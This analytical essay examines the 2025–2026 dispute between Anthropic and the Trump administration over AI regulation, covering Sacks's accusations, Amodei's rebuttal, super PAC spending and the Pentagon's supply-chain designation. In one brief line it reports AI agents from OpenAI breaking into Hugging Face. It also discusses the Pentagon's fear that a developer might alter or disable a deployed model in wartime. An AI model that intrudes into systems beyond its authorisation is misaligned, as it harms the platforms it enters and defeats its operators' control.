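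But Clark was describing his own fear, and the disclosures he asked for would apply to his own company. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, a TechCrunch reporter who heard the speech wrote that it "certainly felt like a genuine account". One listener's impression is weak evidence, but Sacks had said in May that Anthropic's leaders believed their warnings. The charge of fear-mongering therefore fails by Sacks's own account if it means spreading a fear one doesn't share. If it means spreading more fear than the evidence justifies, the charge depends on how dangerous AI is, which the boat and the signs of situational awareness don't settle.

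### 14 to 20 October: Sacks, Krishnan and Clark

Sacks replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the post on 14 October.

The first sentence is about Anthropic's motive and method, which outsiders can only infer. The second makes a causal claim, which anyone can compare with the record of state legislation. Either claim could be true without the other, since Anthropic could have wanted to capture its regulators but had little influence on the states, or it could have influenced them a great deal for the public good.

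Sacks's post quoted Clark's post about the essay, so the essay clearly prompted it. But the essay did not discuss state laws, which suggests that the grievance was older. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* traced the dispute to SB 53, and 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* traced Sacks's complaints to both SB 53 and Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium. These inferences are reasonable, but Sacks's 14 October post named neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium, so writing that he attacked Anthropic "for endorsing SB 53" presents an inference as fact.

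Krishnan joined the dispute the same week. According to the TechCrunch article, he urged AI safety advocates to talk to "people in the real world" who use and sell the technology. He was criticising the safety movement as a whole for being out of touch, which is a milder charge than regulatory capture.

Clark responded in an interview for a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025), published on 15 October. The Decoder relayed his main points. Clark found the attack "perplexing", since Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and had "a slightly different view" in some. He said the company had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted, and would have preferred a federal standard. On X, he argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry. He compared disclosure to the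 labels on food and medicine, and said it might prevent restrictive regulation like that faced by nuclear power.

Around 16 October Sacks denied that the administration was targeting Anthropic. "Nothing could be further from the truth," he wrote, pointing out that the White House had recently approved Claude for use across the government, according to Crypto News Navigator. He said that Anthropic had chosen to position itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration", a remark also reported in Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). He also accused the company of keeping liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

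On 20 October, after the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, Sacks wrote that the real issue was the company's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California". SB 53 does not regulate the political content of AI models.

Within a week, Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking commercial advantage, of partisan opposition and of promoting left-wing values. These accusations are compatible, but they imply different motives, so evidence against one does not refute the others. On All-In in March 2026, he said that by capture he had meant that Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", under which companies would need approval to release a model or sell advanced chips abroad. He allowed that the motive might be ideological rather than a wish to keep out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). That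 is close to his position in May 2025. It is also a weaker accusation than "regulatory capture" suggests, because it does not depend on the company profiting from the rules.

### 21 October: Amodei's statement, claim by claim

Amodei published his reply on 21 October, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) had reported it by 3:18 p.m. UTC. He listed facts against what he called "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies, without naming Sacks or using the words "capture" or "fear".

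Amodei wrote that the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense) had awarded Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement in July to develop prototypes for national security. The Washington Examiner confirms the agreement but describes the $200 million as a ceiling, so outsiders would need spending records to find out how much the Pentagon paid. Even the full amount would have been $100 million a year, or about 1.4% of Anthropic's revenue at the rate Amodei gave. The agreement shows that the Pentagon wanted Claude, but it has no bearing on whether the White House was right about state laws.

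Amodei also cited Anthropic's $1 offer to federal agencies. FedScoop confirms the offer and reports that OpenAI and Google made similar deals, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was especially close to the administration.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had disagreed with "a single proposed amendment" in the One Big Beautiful Bill, the moratorium. The wording is loose, since the moratorium was part of the bill the House passed, and the Senate's amendment removed it. It is harder to check whether Anthropic opposed only that provision. Semafor's headline in May called Anthropic an adversary of the whole bill, but the only lobbying Albergotti described was over preemption, which fits Amodei's account. Federal lobbying disclosures can't settle the question because they list the bills a company lobbied on but don't require it to give its position.

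The claim also covers only disagreements over one bill, so it is not evidence that Anthropic differed from the White House on just one issue. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about SB 53, chip exports to China and surveillance by law enforcement as well, and Amodei raised the first two later in the statement.

Outsiders can easily check that Anthropic preferred a federal standard before the dispute. In mid-September, a month earlier, its executives were in Washington to press for national transparency rules, according to Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI's economic impact* (2025). The company had already proposed its own transparency framework as a model for federal law. Amodei therefore did not invent the preference to placate Sacks. Axios judged his statement to be damage control, but consistent with the positions Anthropic had held all along.

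Amodei wrote that SB 53 exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million and so applies only to the very largest AI companies. But the act requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report on new models and safety incidents. In practice Amodei was nearly right, because few companies with so little revenue can afford to train a model above the act's computing threshold. A well-funded startup with little revenue could still be covered, though, and that is the kind of company Sacks said he was worried about.

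He added that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Comparing the date and revenue figure in Anthropic's framework with the successive drafts of the bill would test this claim. He also argued that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic, since tens of thousands of them are its customers. This shows that Anthropic wants startups to exist, but the argument doesn't cover startups that compete with it by training rival models.

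Amodei said that the evidence contradicted claims that Claude was uniquely politically biased. He cited a January study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which he said found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less biased than most major rivals. He also cited a May study from Stanford of users' perceptions of bias in various models. Outsiders wrote both studies, and anyone can check his summary against them. But by October Sonnet 3.5 was an old model, and for newer ones he relied on Anthropic's own tests. In November Anthropic published another test of its own, in which its latest model scored 94% for political even-handedness (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*).

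Being no more biased than competitors is also a limited defence, because all the models might lean the same way. Even perfect data on bias would largely fail to answer the "backdoor" accusation, which was about the laws Anthropic supported.

Several of Amodei's smaller claims need less discussion:

| Amodei's claim | What outsiders can establish |
|---|---|
| Claude runs on classified networks | Well supported. Officials critical of Anthropic told Albergotti that in some cases only Claude, among the top models, had clearance for top-secret work. |
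| Anthropic hires from both parties | True. Albergotti named two staff members who had worked for Republicans alongside the Biden officials. He did not compare their influence. |
| Amodei attended an energy summit with Trump and they had a good conversation | His attendance is easy to check, but the tone of the conversation isn't. Other Anthropic executives went to the White House events he listed. |
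| Anthropic alone refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, and loses significant revenue | Competitors' terms of service can confirm or refute "alone". Anthropic gave no figure for the lost revenue. |

Amodei defended Anthropic's support for one California bill but did not answer the accusation that the company was principally responsible for state regulation.

### Was Anthropic "principally responsible"?

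Sacks was right that states were passing a lot of AI legislation. Albergotti counted 600 bills in 2024, 100 of which became law. Tene counted more than 1,000 that the moratorium would have stalled in 2025. The two may have defined an AI bill differently, so the exact growth is uncertain.

Anthropic would be principally responsible for the number of state bills only if it had contributed more to it than anyone else. The reporting on the dispute links the company to one state bill of 2025, SB 53, and its support came late. It endorsed the bill in September, but Congress was already debating the moratorium, a reaction to the number of state bills, in May. In 2024 Anthropic had given SB 1047 only hesitant support.

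Wiener based SB 53 on the recommendations of Newsom's expert group, so the bill did not originate with Anthropic either. Anthropic may have helped shape it in private before endorsing it, given that the final text closely matches what the company requested in 2024. California's lobbying reports would not settle this, since they show which bills a company lobbied on but not what it asked for.

The endorsement could still have helped the bill become law, since no other major AI company gave one. The Decoder noted that OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it". The governor had vetoed the last bill and might well have found it easier to sign one that a leading developer accepted. Anthropic was the most prominent corporate supporter of one important state law, which is much less than Sacks claimed. But counting bills would understate its role, because a law covering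 the developers of the most capable models matters more to the industry than dozens of minor bills.

A defender of Sacks could argue that Anthropic's larger contribution was to oppose the moratorium, which would have stopped states from regulating AI. In doing so, Anthropic split with the large technology companies that wanted it. But the moratorium had many other opponents, and it failed after a deal between Republican senators collapsed. In May, before anyone knew the outcome, Albergotti wrote that Anthropic's lobbying probably wouldn't make much difference, because the measure already faced high hurdles in Congress and the courts.

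Sacks may also have used "Anthropic" to mean the whole network of funders and advocacy groups he had described on the podcast. This would make his claim more plausible, since such groups have worked on AI legislation for years. But Anthropic doesn't control them, and he still needed to prove its relationship with them.

His claim that startups were already suffering is the hardest to assess. He gave no examples in the post. SB 53 didn't take effect until January 2026, so in October 2025 it could have harmed startups only if people were already reacting to it, for instance if investors had become more cautious or companies had begun paying for legal advice.

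### The administration's case

The White House had a serious argument even if Sacks was wrong about who was responsible. It feared that 50 states would write 50 different sets of rules, causing confusion and slowing innovation. Small companies would bear the heaviest burden, because much of the cost of complying with a law is the same whatever the company's size. If each state's law cost $200,000 a year to comply with, 50 of them would cost $10 million. That is about half a day's sales for Anthropic, but half the annual revenue of a startup with $20 million in sales.

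Exemptions reduce this burden but don't remove it. Each state can set its own threshold, so a startup needs a lawyer to find out which laws apply to it. California first proposed a threshold of $100 million, and another state could adopt that figure or a lower one.

Anthropic agreed that a single federal standard would be better than a patchwork, so it and the administration mainly disagreed about what should happen until Congress passed one. Anthropic thought states should act in the meantime because, in Clark's words, the federal government "doesn't have a track record of moving particularly quickly". The administration could reply that a slow Congress might leave the patchwork in place for years, and that states may be reluctant to give up laws they have already passed. But under the moratorium, companies that disliked regulation would have had little reason to want Congress to act.

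China was the administration's other major concern. In October Sacks called it the United States' "chief global competition" in AI and the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to win. Semafor reported that the administration saw Anthropic as hindering its efforts to keep the American lead. On the podcast in May, Sacks had guessed that China might have about a 30% chance of winning the race, and that AI was much less likely to escape human control. He argued that American rules would not bind Chinese developers, so a country that tried to eliminate every risk from AI might lose the lead to one that took fewer precautions.

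This argument would matter even to someone who shared Clark's fears, because a race won by less careful developers could make a catastrophe more likely. But the probabilities alone don't settle it, since a 3% chance of a disaster ten times as bad as defeat deserves as much attention as a 30% chance of defeat. A law should be judged by how much it would change each risk, and it is hard to see how SB 53's disclosure duties would make the United States lose its lead. Amodei answered that selling advanced chips to China was a far greater danger to that lead than a state law for the largest companies.

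Sacks also feared government power. He said frightening people was a proven way to make them demand more of it, and that the greatest danger was a government that used AI to control its citizens. He cited Biden's executive order on AI and the rules restricting chip sales worldwide as steps in that direction. This objection applies even if Anthropic is sincere, since honest warnings can also lead to bad laws.

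It applies better to a licensing system than to SB 53, which doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Sacks had stronger evidence on chips, where Anthropic openly supported export controls, than on models, where little evidence was available in October 2025. His prediction looked more accurate by the end of November 2026, when Amodei proposed that governments should have the power to prevent the training and release of AI models, as Freedom Bunker reported.

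## Reading the reactions of other firms and investors

Other technology companies and investors also reacted to the dispute, and most of them had money at stake. Some made it politically harder to back AI laws, for example by funding a campaign against a bill's sponsor. Their reactions also suggest whom they expected such laws to hurt.

### Who took sides in October 2025

Anthropic's most prominent defender was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock. He called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that Greylock had invested in it, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). He also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for trying to deploy AI safely, and criticised unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". His praise for Anthropic is weak evidence because he stands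 to gain from its good reputation. His praise for three of its competitors is slightly more informative, but it implies that Anthropic isn't unusual.

Sacks replied by attacking Hoffman's politics, calling him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". He did not point to Greylock's shares, which would have suited his theory that Anthropic's talk of safety was commercial.

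Elon Musk endorsed Sacks with a single word. He had a commercial motive, since his company xAI competes with Anthropic, and a personal one, since Hoffman's list of responsible labs had left xAI out. It is unclear from so short an endorsement whether he believed the charge of regulatory capture.

Besides telling the safety movement to talk to ordinary users, Krishnan accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of exploiting its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country", a grievance about the state that Sacks shared. Krishnan had been a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz before joining the White House, and Sacks had co-founded a venture firm, so both knew startup investors' worries at first hand. Their backgrounds don't make the worries insincere, but like Hoffman, they saw the dispute as investors would.

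Nolan quotes no executive from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta or Nvidia. One article isn't enough to show that they all kept quiet, but they had good reason to. Large technology companies had wanted the moratorium that Anthropic opposed, so they could benefit from Sacks's attack without joining it, and a company that defended Anthropic might have been attacked next.

The political spending of other firms and investors is easier to trace than their opinions. Meta planned to put $20 million into a super PAC in California and $45 million into another for state races elsewhere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft had ordinary corporate committees that gave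 to both parties, and Nvidia had no such committee.

### Who paid for Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, was the largest opponent of state AI laws in the 2026 elections. It supports candidates who want a single national approach to AI that would override state laws. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Los Angeles Times noted that Andreessen Horowitz had invested billions in AI startups, including the coding company Cursor and LM Arena, a site that ranks AI models. Neither is known for training models at the scale SB 53 covers, but a startup investor might still fear that later state laws would cover smaller companies.

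Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, lists $50.3 million in receipts, including interest, between 15 August and 31 December 2025. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the group raised another $25 million in the next quarter, all from a16z and its two founders.

| Donor | August to December 2025 | January to March 2026 |
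|---|---|---|
| a16z and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $25 million | $25 million |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | None |
| Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million | None |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | None |

The a16z donation is dated 22 August, 17 days before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so the investors didn't create the committee to punish that endorsement. But because the committee launched first, Anthropic could foresee that supporters of state AI laws would face well-funded opponents.

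The group has given much larger totals, saying that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026) and more than $140 million by April 2026 (Axios). These figures include nonprofit groups, which don't have to name their donors, and may also include promised money. In December 2025, Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* credited Brockman and the a16z founders with $50 million each, twice what the committee had received from either by then. The founders later paid the other half, but Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to do so, calling the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. It helps to say whether a quoted total comes from the filings or from the group.

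By late November 2026 the network had raised $80.8 million in disclosed donations and spent $37.3 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which compiles FEC data. Of that spending, $18.8 million went to supporting Republicans, $10.3 million to supporting Democrats and $8.2 million to opposing Democrats. The main committee passes money to American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which works in Democratic races.

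Who ultimately received the money is less clear. The network paid more than $30 million to new Delaware companies for services including advertising and consulting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis in The Intercept. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC that these payments hid the real suppliers. Leading the Future has defended its methods as legal, and the FEC had too few commissioners to rule on the complaint.

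### The campaign against Alex Bores

To the nearest $100,000, all the money the network spent opposing candidates went toward opposing Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. He had sponsored the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed would require AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents to the state's attorney general, and ensure that their models posed no unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in losses.

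The network was open about why it opposed Bores. In its first advertisement against him, in December 2025, it said his bill would let "dysfunctional bureaucrats" regulate AI and "crush innovation", Popular Information reported. Think Big called his legislation "ideological and politically motivated", according to Common Dreams. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir and a backer of the network, accused Bores of trying to "harass and slow us down, and make us lose to China". Unlike Anthropic, Bores can therefore show that his opponents attacked him over an AI bill.

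Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026, but AI money was spent on both sides, so his loss doesn't show that AI money beat him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favours stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic, spent a combined $21.3 million for and against Bores. Think Big accounted for $8.2 million of this, so about $13 million must have come from Public First's side. If that money supported him, as Public First's aims suggest, more AI money was spent for him than against him.

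The network did not harm other sponsors of AI laws during the year. Transformer's *Think Big*, a tracker with data to 1 December 2026, lists 17 candidates on whom the committee spent money, and the committee supported all of them except Bores. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, was leading in his race for Congress when TechCrunch reviewed the results, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Colorado voters elected Manny Rutinel, who had campaigned on his support for state AI laws.

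One expensive attack can still frighten many legislators. Sacha Haworth, director of the Tech Oversight Project, an industry critic, said that the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. If the threat worked, the network would have needed to attack only a few people, so its short list of targets doesn't show that the threat failed.

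The threat from the AI super PACs probably weakened before November. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and quoted observers who thought the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Leading the Future spent the most late in the campaign on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost despite about $5 million in support. Republicans did badly across the country, so her defeat is poor evidence about AI in particular.

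### 1789 Capital's refusal to invest

In early 2026 Anthropic also lost a possible investor, at least partly because of its views on regulation. While raising $30 billion, it approached 1789 Capital, a venture firm that supports Trump and has one of his sons as a partner. The firm considered investing at least $100 million but declined for ideological reasons, citing Anthropic's lobbying for AI regulation, its leaders' criticism of Trump, and the former Biden officials on its staff, according to Mint's *'Woke' AI spat escalates between Pentagon and Anthropic*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

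The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the decision. Omeed Malik, the firm's president, was publicly cool towards Anthropic at a defence technology event in Florida, where he joked that not every technology company had embraced defence and coughed out Anthropic's name. The joke makes the refusal easier to believe, but it was about military work, so it doesn't confirm that regulation was among the reasons or show how much it mattered.

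The refusal cost Anthropic almost nothing. Mint describes the possible investment as nine figures, so it would have been at most about 3% of the round, and Anthropic raised the full amount from others. These included Founders Fund, the firm of early Trump supporter Peter Thiel, so conservative investors as a group had not shut Anthropic out. Because the loss had several causes and Anthropic recovered it at once, by the tests set out earlier it can't show how much the company wanted binding law.

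The decision not to invest may reveal more about 1789, which passed up shares in a company that The Next Web was calling the world's most valuable startup by July. But a firm that thought the price too high might also prefer to give a principled reason.

### Whether the attacks deterred rivals

A fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that firms had learned to stay on the White House's good side. That is plausible but hard to test, because the attacks deterred a developer only if it would otherwise have backed a law. No other large AI company had endorsed SB 53 even before Sacks spoke.

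The White House also criticized people who shared its views on regulation. In October 2025 a person familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News that it was "a slap in the face" for companies to fund Leading the Future, because the group had hired a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. Popular Information thought the warning was working, since the group's first two advertisements promoted a "Trump Conservative" and attacked a Democrat. If so, companies may have learned to avoid helping Democrats, which is a different lesson from avoiding support for AI laws.

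Anthropic stood apart most clearly over an open letter in July 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led the signatories in urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed and that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline. An earlier story in The Next Web seems to have described OpenAI as absent, so OpenAI may have signed late.

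Self-interest could explain most of these choices. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. Google and OpenAI had released open models, although they earn far more from closed ones. Anthropic sells only closed models, and a restriction on open ones would remove some of its cheapest competition. But a developer that feared misuse would also refuse to sign, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. The refusal is therefore consistent with both sincere concern and regulatory capture. It does show that Anthropic was willing to be isolated nine months after Sacks's attack, though it may have benefited from being isolated on this issue.

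Anthropic also sought allies in the administration. It used Harrison Fields, Trump's deputy press secretary until August 2025, as a consultant, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*, an article hostile to Trump. Fields said he was not on Anthropic's staff and did not lobby for it.

The date of the hire matters because it bears on whether Anthropic was reacting to the attack. The newsletter PunchUp, which broke the story, reported that the work started in 2025, while Anthropic reportedly said 2024, before Fields joined the White House. If Anthropic's date is right, the hire can't have been meant to repair the damage from October 2025. Even a later date would be weak evidence about the company's sincerity, because a developer needs access to Republicans whether it wants a law passed or wants to be left alone.

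### Two other developers that backed rules

Musk backed SB 1047 more plainly than Anthropic did. On 26 August 2024 he wrote on X that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, which would have applied to xAI if it trained a large enough model. He faced no visible punishment for it. Trump gave him a prominent role in government the next January, and when they fell out in mid-2025, it was over the federal budget. In the 2026 campaign Musk was again the largest single donor, giving more than $445 million, mostly to Republicans, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

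Musk had little to fear when he endorsed a California AI bill in August 2024, because Sacks wasn't in government and Congress wasn't trying to block state laws. His endorsement is therefore weak evidence of commitment, and it doesn't show that a developer could safely back state AI laws under Trump. Fourteen months later, he sided with Sacks against a company that had backed a milder California law.

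OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, Reuters reported that day. The administration's hostility to Anthropic was already well known. The next day the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, announced a deal giving governments a 50% discount on ChatGPT usage until the end of 2028, as Bot Mutiny reported. Officials had presumably negotiated the deal before OpenAI's call, but they didn't cancel it. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI the same week, but it was unrelated to the company's views on regulation. According to Axios, it concerned a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

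Neither Musk nor OpenAI seems to have suffered politically for asking for regulation. OpenAI had asked for national rules, which the administration also said it preferred to a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic had wanted national rules too, but it had also fought the moratorium and backed a state law while Congress did nothing. Party politics may matter as much. Miller and colleagues reported that the Brockmans gave $50 million in the 2026 campaign, mainly to Republicans. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris. With only three developers to compare, and so many differences between them, nobody can say which difference protected OpenAI.

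### When most developers ask for rules

By the summer of 2026, developers had a new reason to want regulation. The government had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model case by case. Constantin (2026) writes in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives at frontier developers told Politico this was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. With written rules, developers would at least know what officials could demand, so even a developer that cared nothing for safety could want a law.

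In the decision rule, V had risen for insincere developers. R had probably risen too, since the Daily Caller News Foundation reported that 56% of voters in exit polls called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. OpenAI's experience suggests that C was low, at least for a call for national rules. All three make an insincere developer more likely to ask for regulation.

Suppose again that 50 of 100 developers are sincere, and that endorsing a law brings heavy political backlash, so only 40% of the sincere developers and 5% of the insincere ones do it. On average, 20 sincere and 2.5 insincere developers endorse the law, so an endorser has an 89% chance of being sincere. Now suppose that endorsing becomes popular and brings little backlash, and the rates rise to 95% and 85%. With 47.5 sincere endorsers and 42.5 insincere ones, the chance falls to 53%, so an observer learns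 almost nothing from an endorsement, even if its wording is the same as before.

As endorsement becomes less informative about a developer's sincerity, silence becomes more informative. In this example, when the political penalty for speaking up is large, 30 sincere and 47.5 insincere developers stay silent, so a silent developer has a 39% chance of being sincere. When the penalty is small, 2.5 sincere and 7.5 insincere developers stay silent, and the chance falls to 25%.

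An observer should therefore judge each endorsement by how much it was expected to hurt the developer at the time. OpenAI's call in September 2026 doesn't weaken the evidence from Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 a year earlier, but it means Anthropic now earns less credit for repeating that it wants federal rules.

Developers that all ask for "national rules" may still want different laws, and those differences can again distinguish one developer from another. OpenAI, for example, would give up more by accepting a federal law that left California's and New York's state laws in place than by supporting one that replaced them.

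## Listing the costs and finding what each was for

The federal government could hurt Anthropic far more than rivals or investors could, and in 2026 it tried to. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the Pentagon labelled the company a danger to national security, and the Commerce Department restricted its newest models. Counting all of these as consequences of backing regulation would overstate the effect, because officials had other complaints about the company.

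Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms has a 30% chance of being blacklisted, or 40% if it has also supported state AI laws. If blacklisting would cost it $100 million, supporting the laws raises its expected loss by $10 million, and only that increase is a cost of the support. If the company is blacklisted, an observer should attribute about a quarter of the loss (10 points out of 40) to its support for the laws and the rest to its refusal.

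Nobody knows the real percentages, but what officials said when they acted, and what both sides wrote internally, can suggest whether support for regulation added much.

| Date | Cost | Size | Stated reason | Evidence that backing regulation contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sacks's public attacks; lost standing with officials | No figure | Regulatory capture and a "state regulatory frenzy" | Direct: Sacks named state regulation |
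| Early 2026 | 1789 Capital declines to invest | At least $100 million, which other investors replaced | Ideology, according to unnamed sources | Lobbying for regulation was one of several reported reasons |
| 27 February 2026 | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Claude | Government contracts brought in under 1% of revenue | Anthropic tried to "strong-arm" the Pentagon | Amodei's opinion in a leaked memo |
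| 27 February to 4 March 2026 | The Pentagon bars its contractors from dealing with Anthropic and designates it a supply-chain risk under two laws | Anthropic forecast billions in lost revenue if the measures stood | Limits on military use; hostility in the press | The same memo |
| From March 2026 | The Pentagon phases out Claude, despite an agreement worth up to $200 million | At most $200 million | Same as for the designation | The same memo |
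| June 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No figure; all customers lost access for a time | Security | None |
| September 2026 | Trump mocks Amodei on Truth Social | No figure | Unclear | Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI that month |

### The quarrel over military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on 27 August, these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

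In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026) dates the request to September 2025, the month in which Anthropic endorsed SB 53. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Because that rule applies to all suppliers, it is poor evidence of a grudge against Anthropic, even though the timing of the request looks suspicious.

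Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

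That refusal is the clearest costly signal in this case. Anthropic knew the penalty and the deadline, and as far as it knew, it could avoid the penalty by signing. But the refusal shows how much the company wanted two limits on the use of its product. A company could want those limits without caring whether any legislature passed an AI law.

Trump posted his order on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, apparently before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

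Neither post mentioned AI legislation. Hegseth did accuse the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", the movement that Sacks had blamed for Anthropic's regulatory agenda in May 2025. The older hostility may have carried over into the contract dispute, but the evidence is weak, because an official angry only about the contract could have used the same familiar insult.

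### The Pentagon's reasons and Anthropic's claim of retaliation

A supply-chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts official use of the supplier's products. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called its use against Anthropic unprecedented. The Pentagon justified the designation with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had negotiated with Amodei.

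Michael said the risk had grown because Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a say in operational decisions, and become "increasingly hostile" in the press during the talks. Its leaders had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Government lawyers told the court that the company posed an "unacceptable risk to national security", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026).

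In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made a more moderate case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought the Pentagon couldn't be sure of a critical supplier that kept control over lawful military uses. That worry is reasonable, because nobody can fully inspect what a developer has trained into a model, and Anthropic had said openly that it would not allow some lawful uses.

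Fear of sabotage doesn't explain everything the government did, and some of its actions suggest it had no such fear. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government gave up that part of its argument. The Pentagon had also given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the two restrictions in place. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

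Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements about AI safety, in what it called an "unprecedented campaign of retaliation" (MLex, *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*). Those statements cover more than the contract and might include its support for regulation.

The most direct evidence for such a link is a memo that Amodei sent to Anthropic's staff on 27 February and that The Information published days later. He wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured the company because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation, and had held to its red lines. He was writing for employees rather than a court or the public, so he probably believed it. But he had reason to give staff a flattering explanation on a bad day for the company, and he was guessing at other people's motives. None of the four reasons in Michael's memo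 concerned legislation.

From the end of February, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought that supporting regulation had helped provoke the president's anger at the company. This belief matters even if he was wrong, because a developer acts on the costs it expects. His support after that date is therefore better evidence of commitment than the endorsement of SB 53, which came when he had no reason to expect anything so severe.

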